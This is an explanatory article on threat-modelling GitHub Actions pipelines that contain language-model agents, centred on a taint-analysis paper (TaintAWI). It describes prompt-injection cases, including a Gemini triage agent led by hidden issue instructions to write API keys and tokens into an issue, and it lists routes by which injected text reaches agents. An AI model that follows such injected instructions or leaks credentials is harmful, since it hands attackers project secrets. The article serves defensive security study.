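# Threat-modelling software pipelines that contain AI: tracing attacker influence from events to effects

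## Event-driven pipelines, language-model agents and threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out, before any attack, who might attack a system, what they could reach and what would stop them. Security engineers have long done this for web applications and networks. A newer subject is the automated pipeline that builds, tests and publishes software, especially one in which a language model reads messages from the public and acts on them. Open-source projects depend on bug reports and patches from strangers, so their pipelines have to accept input from anyone. The same pipelines hold the credentials that can change the project's code. Modelling such a system is mostly a matter of tracing a stranger's text from where it arrives to whatever it can influence.

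### How GitHub Actions runs a job

Continuous integration is the practice of merging small changes often and automatically building and testing each one. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has a built-in service for this called GitHub Actions. An *event* is something that happens in a repository, the project's store of code and discussion. Examples include pushing new code, opening an issue, leaving a comment, or opening a pull request, which is a proposed change that the maintainers may merge. A *workflow* is a text file in the repository that lists the events that start it and the *jobs* to run. Jobs can run in sequence or in parallel, and each consists of *steps*. A step is either a short shell script (a list of operating-system commands) or a call to an *action*, a packaged component that somebody else may have written. Each job runs on a machine called a *runner*,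 which is usually a virtual machine that GitHub supplies, though a project can also use its own servers.

Workflows do more than test code. GitHub's documentation includes an example workflow that adds the appropriate labels whenever someone creates a new issue.

Most jobs need credentials. GitHub issues each job a temporary *access token*, a string that lets whoever holds it act on the repository within set permissions, such as reading code, editing issues or pushing commits. Credentials for other services, such as the key that publishes a package, are *secrets*. The project stores them in its settings, and a workflow passes them to the steps that need them. Steps often receive both tokens and secrets as environment variables, named values that any program running in the step can read. GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, points out that an attacker who gets a command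 to run in such a step can also read them.

A job's authority depends partly on the event that started it. When an outsider opens a pull request, a workflow on the ordinary `pull_request` trigger gets read-only permissions and no secrets, according to GitHub Security Lab, while workflows that respond to issues, comments or pushes can have more. Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the job the permissions and secrets of the repository that receives the pull request. It exists because some chores on an outsider's pull request, such as labelling, need write access. StepSecurity, a pipeline security company, describes combining this trigger with fetching and running the outsider's code as a common and dangerous pattern. Maintainers can narrow the token's permissions in the workflow file, which would have reduced the damage in many of the cases below.

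### Where the agent goes, and what it inherits

A language-model agent is a program that gives a model a task and a set of tools, such as reading files, running commands or editing issues, and carries out the tool calls that the model produces. To add one to a workflow, teams usually call a ready-made action and fill in its prompt. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) lists the AI actions with at least 100 references in downstream workflows. Some, such as `testdriverai/action`, run an agent. Others, such as `actions/ai-inference`, only return a response to a prompt, and any effect on the repository comes from later steps that use the response. The paper therefore distinguishes Prompt-to-Agent paths, where outside text reaches an agent that can itself act, from Prompt-to-Script paths, where the model's output affects what a later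 script does.

In both designs, the prompt input is the *prompt boundary*, the input through which a program passes text to a model or agent. An *agentic workflow* is an automated job, triggered by an event, in which a language-model agent reads context and can use tools.

A conventional version of the labelling workflow searches the issue for keywords and applies a label by a fixed rule. An agentic version puts the issue's title and body in a prompt, asks for the best label, and lets the agent apply it. The agent needs only a token that can edit issues, but permissions are set for the whole job. If the same job later pushes a commit, say to update a changelog, the agent's step also runs with a token that can write to the code. The stranger who wrote the issue has no such permission. When a request arrives with a valid token, GitHub checks what the token allows, but it can't check whether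 the issue's text led the agent to make the request.

### Assets, attackers and boundaries

A *threat model* is a statement of which things need protecting (the *assets*), who might attack them, what that attacker can do, and by which routes. In a pipeline the obvious assets are the token and the secrets, which matter mainly for the access they give. The compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, shows how much an attacker can do with a stolen token. It was part of a campaign named hackerbot-claw, which came to light around the start of March 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), malicious code ran during a build step, and nineteen minutes later the attacker was using a stolen access token to push commits. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted 178 releases and published a suspicious extension for a code editor. By then the assets at risk included the machines of people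 who had never visited Trivy's repository.

*Attacker capability* means the access and abilities an attacker starts with in the threat model. Assuming too little leaves out real attacks, while assuming unlimited capability makes the threat model unhelpful, because an attacker who already has the administrator's password can compromise any system.

To connect attackers with assets, analysts draw a *data-flow diagram*. It shows the outside parties, the processes that handle data, the places that store data, and arrows for the data moving between them. For the agentic labelling workflow, arrows run from the stranger to GitHub's store of issues, from that store into the job, and then into the prompt. Another arrow runs from the agent back to the repository, where the job's token authorises the agent's actions. A *trust boundary* is a line across the diagram where data passes between parts that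 deserve different degrees of trust. Analysts look most closely at the arrows that cross a trust boundary, often using a list of threat categories such as STRIDE.

The first boundary lies where the issue text enters the job. A second, between the agent and the script that uses its answer, is easier to overlook. A conventional diagram would show no boundary there, because the agent's output comes from inside the job under the project's own credentials, but the stranger's text may have shaped that output. Whether to draw a boundary there depends on how influence travels through a program, which security engineers have a technique for tracking.

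### Taint analysis

*Taint analysis* follows attacker-influenced data through a program by marking it. Three lines of an ordinary web shop, with no AI anywhere, are enough to show the parts:

```
name  = form["customer_name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
database.run(query)
```

The first line reads a *source*, a value that an attacker can write, so the analysis marks `name` as tainted. The second line builds a new string from `name`, which passes the mark to `query`. This is called *propagation*. The third line is a *sink*, an operation where attacker influence can have an effect that matters for security. Here, a visitor who types database syntax in place of a name can change what the query does. The analysis reports a path because a tainted value has reached a sink.

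A *sanitizer* is an operation that makes tainted data safe for a particular sink. For example, the shop could send the query and the name to the database separately, so that the database never parses the name as syntax. A good analysis would then drop the report. The same name could still do harm if the shop pasted it into a web page, because a sanitizer for one sink may not work for another. The broader term *guard* covers any check enforced outside the model that stops an attacker from reaching or completing a path. This includes checks that don't sanitize data, such as a rule that only maintainers can start a workflow.

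No analysis tracks influence perfectly, and it can err in two ways. Suppose the shop compares `name` with a list of known customers and stops if it finds no match. An analysis that does not account for the comparison will still report the path. This is *over-approximation*, which counts influence that cannot occur and so produces false alarms. Now suppose the shop writes `name` to a file and a second program reads it back. An analysis that does not follow data through files will lose the mark and report nothing. This is *under-approximation*, which leads to missed attacks. False alarms take up the analyst's time, while a missed path stays open until somebody else finds it.

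Language models make the choice harder. An analyst can read an ordinary function and work out which inputs affect its result, but nobody can do that reliably by inspecting a model's weights. TaintAWI, the detection tool in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, deliberately over-approximates. Once tainted data reaches an agent's prompt input, the tool treats the outputs of that call as attacker-influenced and keeps tracking them. In the labelling workflow, even a one-word answer such as "bug" is treated as attacker-influenced. This is a sensible default for a search tool, which should miss little, but it doesn't show how many of the reported paths an attacker could actually use.

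### Script injection needs no model

Outside text could take over pipelines well before they contained language models. A workflow often needs details of the event that started it, such as an issue's title, and GitHub lets the workflow's writer refer to them in a shell script with template expressions. GitHub replaces each expression with its value before the shell starts. If the value came from a stranger, the stranger's text becomes part of the program, and the shell cannot distinguish it from the lines the maintainer wrote. This is *script injection*, and it has the same structure as the database example: the title is the source, the substitution propagates the taint, and the shell is the sink.

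A campaign in September 2026 tried this on a large scale. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's 29 October report on research by the security company Radware. By 13 October Radware had identified 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. Most of these posts went up within 43 minutes on 1 September. The targets included Trivy again, Google's langextract, the package collection Homebrew Cask and GitHub's own documentation. Each post carried a shell command inside an HTML comment, which does not appear on the rendered page, so a maintainer reading the post in a browser would not have seen the command, but the workflow received it in the raw text. In a vulnerable workflow the command would collect the environment variables and try to send them to the attacker's server.

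Radware's researchers found the campaign while looking for prompt injection, but its payloads targeted the shell and involved no model. In the workflow logs they examined, they found evidence that the command had run in two cases. They could not say whether the attacker gained write access or altered any code. Owen reports that the maintainers closed or fixed most of the affected repositories.

Radware confirmed only two executions across 61 repositories, whereas Datadog Security Labs reported that hackerbot-claw succeeded against more than half of the repositories it targeted. The measures differ, since Radware could count only what the logs revealed. According to an advisory that Openwall (2026) carried in March, hackerbot-claw scanned for insecure workflows before attacking. This probably explains much of the gap. Such workflows were common, and Datadog Security Labs reports that 38% of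 organizations had a workflow vulnerable to script injection or to dangerous triggers.

The hackerbot-claw cases also show how many things count as a source. InfoQ reports that the hostile text was a branch name in Microsoft's AI-discovery-agent repository and a file name in one of Datadog's repositories. Few people think of either as untrusted input. The Microsoft repository's name suggests an AI product, but the weakness was ordinary script injection. Datadog deployed emergency fixes within nine hours.

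The long-established, dependable remedy for script injection is to pass the outside value to the script as an environment variable and quote it there, so that the shell treats it as data whatever it contains. Radware's researchers also recommend giving workflows the least access they need and keeping those that outsiders can trigger apart from jobs with elevated permissions. These restrictions help even where a workflow fails to handle an outside value safely.

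### Prompt injection works by persuasion

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. In the labelling workflow, a stranger might write an issue whose body asks the agent to do something other than choose a label. This request enters the prompt as plain language beside the maintainer's instructions, and no shell parses it. It has an effect only if the model's next output follows it, either instead of the maintainer's instructions or as well as them.

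Script injection and prompt injection can use the same issue, and the hidden HTML comment works for both, since a model that receives the raw text also receives the comment. Script injection relies on a shell, which follows a grammar and does the same thing each time it runs the same script in the same environment. An analyst can therefore establish from the workflow file whether outside text will run as code. Prompt injection relies on a model, whose response to a hostile passage can vary with the wording and the model version, and sometimes from one run to the next. The analyst can establish from the workflow file that the passage reaches the model, but not how the model will respond.

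The defences differ for the same reason. Quoting works against script injection because the shell's grammar has a place for data that the shell will not execute, but a prompt has no equivalent. A developer can put the issue between markers and tell the model to treat it as untrusted, and model developers can train models to respect such markers. Both measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but neither is a guard in the strict sense, because no other program enforces it.

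Prompt injection gives an attacker less power than shell injection in one respect, because an agent can act only through its tools, while an injected shell command can use whatever the pipeline step can use. If an agent's only tool applies one of five labels, an attacker can do little worse than make it apply the wrong one. Most of this protection disappears if the agent has access to a general command line.

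### The standard attacker

From here on, the attacker is an outsider who can post issues, comments or pull requests but cannot change the project's workflow files, settings or secrets. This is close to the least access an attacker on a public repository can have. Owen reports that Zvika Babo of Radware said of the September campaign that "every user with a GitHub account can try to run this attack". UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took to hijack Microsoft* describes a flaw in the database project Doris that could let an attacker extract credentials with a single pull-request comment. Researchers found the same pattern of misconfiguration in thousands of repositories, and it arises largely because developers copy workflow templates without fully understanding them.

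A pull request gives this attacker control over more inputs than a comment does, including the title, the branch name, the file names and the contents of every file in the proposal. StepSecurity found that in the hackerbot-claw attack on project-akri, the attacker changed an ordinary version script and relied on the project's own workflow to run it. The attacker can also propose an edit to a workflow file, but under `pull_request_target` GitHub uses the receiving repository's version, so the edit does not affect the privileged job unless a maintainer merges it. If the repository is public, the attacker can also read its workflow files, including any prompts written in them.

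Attackers can also use accounts with clean histories. The September posts came from 74 accounts, many with legitimate development records, which led Radware to infer that someone had probably hijacked them. A workflow that trusts accounts for their age or past contributions would have let some of those posts through.

This threat model excludes attackers who begin with stolen maintainer credentials. One example is TeamPCP, a group that, according to Datadog Security Labs, used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy and two compromised versions of the Python package LiteLLM. The exclusion applies only to an attacker's starting access. Whoever attacked Trivy in the hackerbot-claw campaign obtained a token that could push commits directly, and from then on had powers that the standard attacker lacks.

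## Tracing a workflow from event to effect

In December 2025 the security company Aikido showed that an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account could make a project's AI agent act against the project. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a pattern Aikido found in several AI-assisted workflows, which copied the text of issues, pull requests or commits into a model's prompt and gave the model privileged tokens and tools that could change the repository.

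The best-documented case comes from the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where a workflow used a Gemini model to triage new issues. The source was the issue's title and body, which the workflow put into environment variables and then into the prompt. Environment variables are the standard remedy for script injection, and they kept the shell from executing the text, but the model still read it. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests, and one of its four permitted commands could edit an issue. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Aikido's researchers filed an issue containing hidden instructions, and the model followed them, writing the API key and the GitHub token into the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

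According to Daelman, the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, though only some of the workflows have confirmed exploit paths. Aikido does not name the companies, and it sells a scanner for such flaws. It also published free detection rules for Opengrep, a tool that searches code for patterns. The rules mostly match outside text written directly into a prompt field, plus a few risky settings. They don't trace text that passes through another step first, or check what later steps do with the model's answer.

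*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Shenao Wang and colleagues, May 2026) sets out a method that does both. The paper cites Aikido's findings and a later compromise of the coding tool Cline as signs of a wider problem, which it calls *agentic workflow injection*.

### What counts as agentic workflow injection

The paper defines agentic workflow injection as a flaw in which untrusted content from a GitHub event enters a prompt, or something else an agent reads, and then influences the agent or later workflow steps under the workflow's own authority. The attacker is the standard outsider.

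The flaw can be a Prompt-to-Agent (P2A) path, which ends at the agent, or a Prompt-to-Script (P2S) path, which continues through the model's output to a later script. A single workflow can contain both.

The definition excludes several related problems, including script injection in workflows without an agent and attacks that break out of a sandbox. If an action confines its agent, the paper assumes the confinement holds and considers what an attacker could do with the agent's remaining abilities.

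### Sources, sinks and guards

TaintAWI, the paper's detection tool, works from a specification with three parts:

```
T = ⟨Src, Snk, San⟩
```

*Src* is the set of sources, and its contents depend on the event that starts the workflow. For issues, pull requests, comments, reviews and discussions, it includes the text fields that a user fills in. For pull requests and pushes, it also includes branch names and commit messages. Some workflows pass the whole event record as one block of text, and TaintAWI treats the block as a source because it may contain several of those fields.

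*Snk* is the set of sinks. The P2S sinks are operations that change something, such as a command that edits an issue, calls GitHub's API or pushes a commit. For P2A, the sink is the agent's prompt input. TaintAWI does not determine which tool the agent would call after reading the prompt, so a P2A report shows only that outside text reaches an agent with some power to act. The analyst still has to find out how much damage the agent could do.

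*San* is the set of sanitizers and guards. An action can have a built-in guard, such as the `allow-users` setting of `openai/codex-action`, which runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A workflow can have its own guard, usually a condition on who sent the event, how the author is associated with the repository, or whether a maintainer has applied a particular label. TaintAWI ignores a guard whose setting lets everyone through. It also does not count a prompt instruction to ignore injected instructions as a sanitizer or guard.

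The specification needs an entry for each action, because only the action's definition shows which input is the prompt and which output comes from the model. Wang and colleagues built these entries in advance for the survey that supplied the figures below.

### The dependency graph

A workflow file mixes triggers, permissions, scripts, settings and conditions, and each affects execution differently. TaintAWI first converts the file into structured records for the workflow, its jobs and their steps. From these it builds a graph for the workflow *W*:

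```
G_W = (V, E_cf, E_df, α)
```

*V* is the set of nodes. Each node is a value, such as an issue's title, or a place where something runs, such as a step. *E_cf* is the set of control-flow edges, which show what can run after what. *E_df* is the set of data-flow edges, which show where a value can go. α records details about each node, including its job and its position in the file.

TaintAWI finds the simplest edges within one step, for example where a template expression copies an issue's title into a prompt. For shell scripts, it follows common operations such as assigning a variable or writing to a file. It then connects values that cross from one step or job to another. Jobs don't share variables, so a value that leaves a job must pass through a declared output, which the next job refers to by name. A search that only checks prompt fields for outside text will miss many of these connections.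 Finally, TaintAWI looks up each AI action in its specification and labels the prompt inputs, the outputs that a model or agent writes, and any caller restrictions.

### Five rules for propagation and detection

Every node *v* has a taint state τ(*v*), which is ⊤ if the node is tainted and ⊥ if it is not. *A* stands for one use of an AI action, Prompt(*A*) for its prompt inputs, and Output(*A*) for the outputs its model or agent writes. The notation *u* ⇝ *v* means data can flow from *u* to *v* through the graph.

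| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Source initialization | u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤ | Every value that an attacker can write starts out tainted. |
| Workflow propagation | τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤ | Taint follows the data wherever the workflow copies it. |
| P2A detection | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), A ∈ Agentic → P2A | A tainted prompt is a P2A path if the action runs an agent. |
| Output bridging | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤ | A tainted prompt taints everything that the model or agent returns. |
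| P2S detection | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk_P2S → P2S | A tainted output that flows into a sensitive operation is a P2S path. |

Four of the rules will be familiar to anyone who has used taint analysis on a web application, but output bridging is new. In ordinary propagation, the analyst can identify the line of code that copies the data. A model's answer may not repeat any text from the issue it was given, so TaintAWI assumes the influence instead of observing it.

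Outside text must reach an agent's prompt before it can affect the agent's output, so any P2S path through an agentic action is also a P2A path. Only a model call without tools can produce a P2S path that isn't also a P2A path.

The rules as written follow only data-flow edges. Suppose a workflow uses a model to judge whether a pull request looks safe and runs a publishing job if the answer is yes. The answer determines whether the job runs, even if the job never receives it as data. Security researchers call this an *implicit flow*, and an analysis that propagates taint only through copied data can miss it.

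TaintAWI treats a path that satisfies the rules as a candidate, then uses the triggers, conditions and caller restrictions to check whether an outsider could start the run and reach the agent. It reports a vulnerability if no effective guard blocks the taint path.

### From issue title to applied label

The paper's worked example simplifies a workflow from Codex's own repository. When someone opens an issue, a job named `get-labels` uses Codex to choose labels for it. A second job, `apply-labels`, then adds them to the issue. The table traces the text of a stranger's issue from node to node.

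| Node | How influence gets there | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title and body | The stranger writes them | Source initialization |
| `prompt` input of `openai/codex-action` | GitHub inserts the title and body into the maintainer's labelling instructions | Workflow propagation, then P2A detection: **the P2A path ends here** |
| `final-message` output of the same action | Codex writes its answer, a list of labels in JSON, a common data format | Output bridging |
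| `labels` output of the `get-labels` job | The workflow passes the answer out of the job | Workflow propagation |
| `LABELS` variable in the `apply-labels` job | The second job reads the first job's output | Workflow propagation |
| `labels` variable in the shell script | The script extracts the list from the JSON | Workflow propagation |
| Command that adds a label to the issue | The script runs it once for each label | P2S detection: **the P2S path ends here** |

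The guard check comes next. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so the trigger does not keep the stranger out. `openai/codex-action` can restrict who runs it, but this workflow sets `allow-users` to a wildcard that admits everyone. Neither path has an effective guard, and TaintAWI reports both.

Through the P2S path, the stranger can put the wrong labels on their own issue. They cannot affect any other issue, because the second job takes the issue number directly from GitHub's event record, where the stranger cannot change it. On the P2A path, the damage depends on what Codex can do inside the first job. Daelman writes that Codex has a second safety setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner, and that a Codex workflow is vulnerable only if the maintainer has loosened both this setting and the caller setting. TaintAWI counts the open caller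 setting alone as enough. They disagree because they define "vulnerable" differently. Daelman is mainly concerned with leaked credentials, while the paper counts any misuse of the agent's remaining abilities.

An official example workflow for `run-gemini-cli`, Google's action for running Gemini CLI, shows how a small change to the labelling design makes the P2S path worse. The workflow gave the model a batch of issues and prompted it to return issue numbers as well as labels. The later script checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to the batch, so a hostile issue could cause the workflow to relabel another issue or pull request. Google has since fixed the example, but more than 100 workflows in other projects had already adopted it or a close variant.

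### What reusable actions expose

Most teams that add a model to a workflow use somebody else's action, so a weakness in that action's design can affect many workflows. Wang and colleagues collected candidate actions from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace and from keyword searches, and found 1,033 with definitions they could analyse. A language model read each action's definition, documentation and source files and filled in a fixed form. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 forms by hand and agreed with the model on 95.9% of the fields. They reviewed the most widely used actions completely by hand.

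Wang and colleagues classed 160 of the actions as agentic and 572 as plain users of a language model. The other 301 did not use a language model, despite their marketplace category. Of all the actions, 453 had a prompt boundary and 371 had an output written by a model or agent. Only 21 let the workflow's author restrict who could trigger them. The researchers counted 292 actions that could be part of an injection path. An agentic action qualified if it had a prompt boundary, while a plain model action also needed an output that later steps could use.

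These figures describe what the actions offer, and a prompt boundary alone does not make an action vulnerable. But workflow authors must write their own checks if an action has no caller controls. Among the ten AI actions with at least 100 downstream workflows, only `openai/codex-action` and `anthropics/claude-code-action`, which runs Anthropic's coding agent, had caller controls.

### What the scan found

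Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows, from 10,792 repositories, that used at least one action from the survey. The analysis took about twelve minutes on one server. It found 881 workflows in which outside text reached an agent's prompt, or reached a sensitive operation through a model's answer. Effective guards blocked 362 of them, and TaintAWI reported the remaining 519.

The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand. They judged 496 to be exploitable under their threat model and rejected 23 as false alarms, a precision of 95.6%. Of the 496, 103 had a P2A path and 419 had a P2S path, including 26 that had both. Issues were the most common source, appearing in 429 cases. The typical effect, possible in 391 cases, was a change to something on GitHub, such as a label or comment. In 307 cases the path led to a shell command or tool. Only four cases could send data out over the network.

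About half of the paths had at most five nodes, and 49 had more than ten. The longest ones would be hard to notice by reading a workflow file, because the dangerous command may be in a different job from the prompt.

The exploitable cases were unevenly spread among actions. For each of five actions, the table shows the number of exploitable cases divided by the number of workflows that use that action.

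| Action | Built-in caller control | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `anthropics/claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| `openai/codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| `anthropics/claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| `google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| `actions/ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

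The two actions with caller controls have the lowest shares. According to Daelman, both do not run by default when the person who triggered them lacks write permission, so a stranger can reach the agent only if a maintainer switches the protection off. The guard figures also suggest that built-in protection helps, since built-in guards were effective in 335 of the 881 workflows and guards added by the workflow's author were effective in only 56. However, the comparison between actions is not controlled. People may choose `actions/ai-inference` for jobs that handle messages from the public, such as summarising new issues, and those jobs would be more exposed whatever action they used.

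Copying also explains part of the result for `actions/ai-inference`. GitHub's official collection of starter templates included a workflow that summarised each new issue and posted the summary as a comment. The source was the issue's title and body, which were passed to the model, and a template expression pasted the model's response into a shell script. Shell syntax in the response could then run as a command, in a step whose token could write to issues. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the response through an environment variable. An outsider may still influence the wording of the summary, but the shell no longer treats it as part of the script. Projects that had already copied the template did not get the fix automatically, and the old version accounted for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports.

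The 496 cases therefore represent far fewer than 496 independent design mistakes. There are 393 cases with only a P2S path, exactly the number that used `actions/ai-inference`. The finding that P2S is four times as common as P2A depends a good deal on how people used that one action in early 2026, and it may not hold for workflows built around newer agents.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of TaintAWI contributes by switching off one part at a time and counting how many of the 496 cases the tool still found. It found 103 cases without output bridging, and none of the P2S paths. It found 89 without the connections between steps and jobs, and 442 without script analysis. Without the guard check, it still found all 496 cases but produced 881 reports instead of 519, and the analyst would have had to discard the extra 362 by hand.

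The result for output bridging follows largely from the definitions. A P2S path must pass through a model's output, so a tool that never marks outputs cannot find one. The test shows how common such paths are among the confirmed cases, but it doesn't establish whether an attacker can control what the model writes in each of them.

Without the connections between steps and jobs, 14 of the 103 P2A paths disappeared, so even these paths sometimes cross a boundary within the workflow before they reach the agent.

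### How far the evaluation goes

The paper compares TaintAWI with four other tools: Aikido's Opengrep rules, a prompt-injection scanner for workflows, and two general taint analysers, ARGUS and CodeQL. Wang and colleagues supplied the two analysers with TaintAWI's list of agent prompts. None of the four tools found more than 78 of the 496 cases, although each raised more alerts than TaintAWI.

That gap looks larger than it is. All 496 cases came from TaintAWI's own reports, so TaintAWI could not score below 100%, and the other tools got no credit for real vulnerabilities that TaintAWI had missed. The other tools also had no rules for following a model's output. Wang and colleagues chose not to add them to ARGUS and CodeQL because that would have meant rebuilding TaintAWI's main idea in those tools. On P2A paths alone, where the comparison is fairer, the best of the four found 78 of 103.

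To look for vulnerabilities that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers drew 100 alerts at random from each of the four other tools, choosing only alerts that TaintAWI had not raised. Thirteen of these 400 alerts were real vulnerabilities. TaintAWI missed them mainly because of gaps in its action specifications, gaps in its list of dangerous script operations, and data flows in scripts that it could not follow. The four tools had raised more than 5,700 alerts beyond the confirmed cases, counting a workflow once for each tool that flagged it. At the same rate, those alerts would contain nearly 190 more vulnerabilities before removing duplicates. This figure is very rough and leaves out anything that all five tools missed. Although the study gives a good idea of how often TaintAWI's alerts are right, it does not reliably show how many vulnerabilities the tool misses.

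The researchers built the corpus by searching for workflows that refer to an AI action by name. Some projects instead start an agent with a shell command. A workflow that does only this fits the paper's definition, but the search would not find it.

Wang and colleagues judged workflows "exploitable" by reading them. Their appendix goes through the code of two vulnerable workflows and reports no live attack on either. This kind of review can show that a stranger's text reaches the agent or the script with no effective guard in the way, but not whether the model would do what the text asks, or how often. Aikido's test on Gemini CLI did show a model following such instructions, but only in one workflow at one point in time.

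Maintainers' responses to the disclosures offer some outside confirmation. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 cases, but those remained unfixed. The other 343 were new. The researchers prioritised 187 of the new cases, in repositories that had at least one star or a successful workflow run. They formally reported 85 of these. For the other 102, they could find no private way to report the problem, so they first asked the maintainers to provide one. By the time of writing, they had received 26 responses from maintainers, and 24 cases had ended in a fix or an acceptance of the report. Two of the fixed cases, in the medical-imaging tool nnUNet and the model-training toolkit XTuner, are listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. These responses suggest that the paths were real and worth closing. They are weaker evidence that an attack would have worked, because a sensible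 maintainer may add a missing guard without testing whether a model can be fooled.

### GitHub's own scanners

GitHub now offers both rule-based and AI-based checks for some of the same weaknesses. In July 2026, GitHub's release note for CodeQL 2.26.0 announced a new rule-based check for JavaScript and TypeScript code. It looks for injection into a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. As with TaintAWI, people write CodeQL's rules in advance.

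The AI-based checks are part of a feature group called AI Scan. The feature closest in purpose to TaintAWI is AI applications scanning, which detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* explains that this feature has its own control, so turning on the general scanner for pull requests does not turn it on.

The general scanner became available to all eligible projects in October. It covers shell scripts, but GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes its findings as advisory, so they cannot block a merge. The scanner also skips pull requests from *forks*, the separate copies of a repository through which outsiders usually propose changes. If an outsider contributes a badly designed agentic workflow this way, the scanner will not examine it before the merge. A second scanner might find it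 afterwards. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that explores the latest version of the whole repository and concentrates on the code most likely to contain vulnerabilities.

An agent that can explore a repository has an advantage over TaintAWI when it meets an unfamiliar action. Without a specification of the action's prompt and outputs, TaintAWI has nothing to track, but an agent may be able to work these out from the code. But TaintAWI applies the same rules to every workflow, while the agent in GitHub's repository scanner has a fixed time budget and chooses where to look. A clean result from the scanner could mean that the workflow is safe or that the agent looked elsewhere. GitHub's announcement of the scanner gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so we can't yet tell which approach finds more.

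An AI scanner is also exposed to prompt injection, because it reads code and comments that strangers may have written. GitHub's pull-request scanner uses GitHub's own prompts and does not follow the instruction files that many repositories keep for coding agents. This removes one obvious route for injection, but an attacker could still put instructions in the code being scanned.

### Four assumptions

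TaintAWI depends on analysts being able to list the sources, which the paper's own advice shows is hard. The paper recommends that a workflow give the agent only an issue's number and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. An outsider doesn't write the number, so a list of event fields contains no source for this path, even though the agent still reads the outsider's text. Daelman warns that the precaution may achieve little. In Aikido's tests of Anthropic's action with the caller check switched off, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged token, even when Claude had fetched the text itself.

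The output-bridging rule assumes that a tainted prompt taints every output, which probably overstates the attacker's influence when the output is a one-word label. The rule can also miss influence, because it covers only the outputs listed in the action's specification. For example, an agent might leave a file behind, or post a comment that another workflow later reads.

Listing the sinks is no easier than listing the sources, because the importance of an operation can depend on the rest of the project. Even adding a label can be dangerous if another workflow uses that label to mark a maintainer's approval, which TaintAWI accepts as a valid guard. An outsider who can influence which labels an agent applies could then use the labelling workflow to satisfy the other workflow's guard.

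The last assumption is that guards work. Most guards that TaintAWI recognises check who started the run, but that person may not have written the text that the agent reads. A maintainer who asks an agent to look into a stranger's issue will pass any such check, and the agent will read the stranger's text.

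## How outside text enters the prompt, and with what authority

TaintAWI's sources are fields in GitHub's event records. GitHub defines those fields, so an analyst can list them all. But an agent reads much more than the event record, and it often chooses what to read after the job has started. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security design of the company's framework for running agents in Actions, GitHub Agentic Workflows, accepts that agents must take in untrusted inputs and make decisions at run time. Even a complete list of event fields can therefore omit text that a stranger wrote and the model reads.

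### Routes into the prompt

The security company Trail of Bits publishes *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a checklist that a coding agent can follow to audit a project's workflows. Five of its nine categories of weakness are ways for outside text to reach a model. The table combines these five with TaintAWI's sources and adds instruction files, which neither list has a separate entry for.

| Route | Who can write the text | What the workflow file shows |
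|---|---|---|
| Event field pasted into the prompt | Whoever opened the issue or pull request, or left the comment | A template expression inside the prompt |
| Event field passed through an environment variable | The same people | An expression elsewhere in the file, while the prompt has only the variable's name |
| Whole event record | Everyone whose text the record contains | One expression that names none of the fields |
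| Branch name or commit message | The contributor | A template expression |
| Files from the contributor's branch | The contributor | A step that fetches the branch |
| Instruction files in the repository | Whoever wrote the version that the job fetched | Often nothing, if the agent loads them automatically |
| Issues, web pages, logs or tool results read during the run | Anyone who can write to the place the agent reads | At most a command or a permission to read |

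According to Trail of Bits, reviewers miss the environment-variable route most often, because they search the prompt for template expressions and find none. Gemini CLI's own triage workflow used this route.

Files from a contributor's branch were already dangerous before agents, because a job might run them. With an agent, they can be dangerous even if the agent only reads them, because a code comment or a paragraph of documentation can contain instructions. Logs are a less obvious source of instructions. Contributors can choose what their code prints when a test fails, so if a job asks an agent to explain failed builds, they can use that output to give the agent instructions.

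*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* counts 50 exploitable workflows that took in a pull request's title or body, 24 that took in a comment or review, and 18 that took in branch or commit metadata. Issues were a far more common source. These figures don't show that attacks through logs or fetched pages are rare, because the paper's tool, TaintAWI, could count only the sources on its list.

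Instruction files need the most care. Many coding agents load a file such as `CLAUDE.md` from the repository as standing guidance for work there. Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks* notes that these files share one prompt context, and the same authority to act, with everything else the agent takes in. An agent may also load *skills*, packaged instructions for particular kinds of task. Datadog Security Labs points out that skills can arrive with a codebase and sit deep in a subfolder, where a check of the top level would miss them. Some skills can run a command before the model is able to refuse, so the model's caution can't prevent it.

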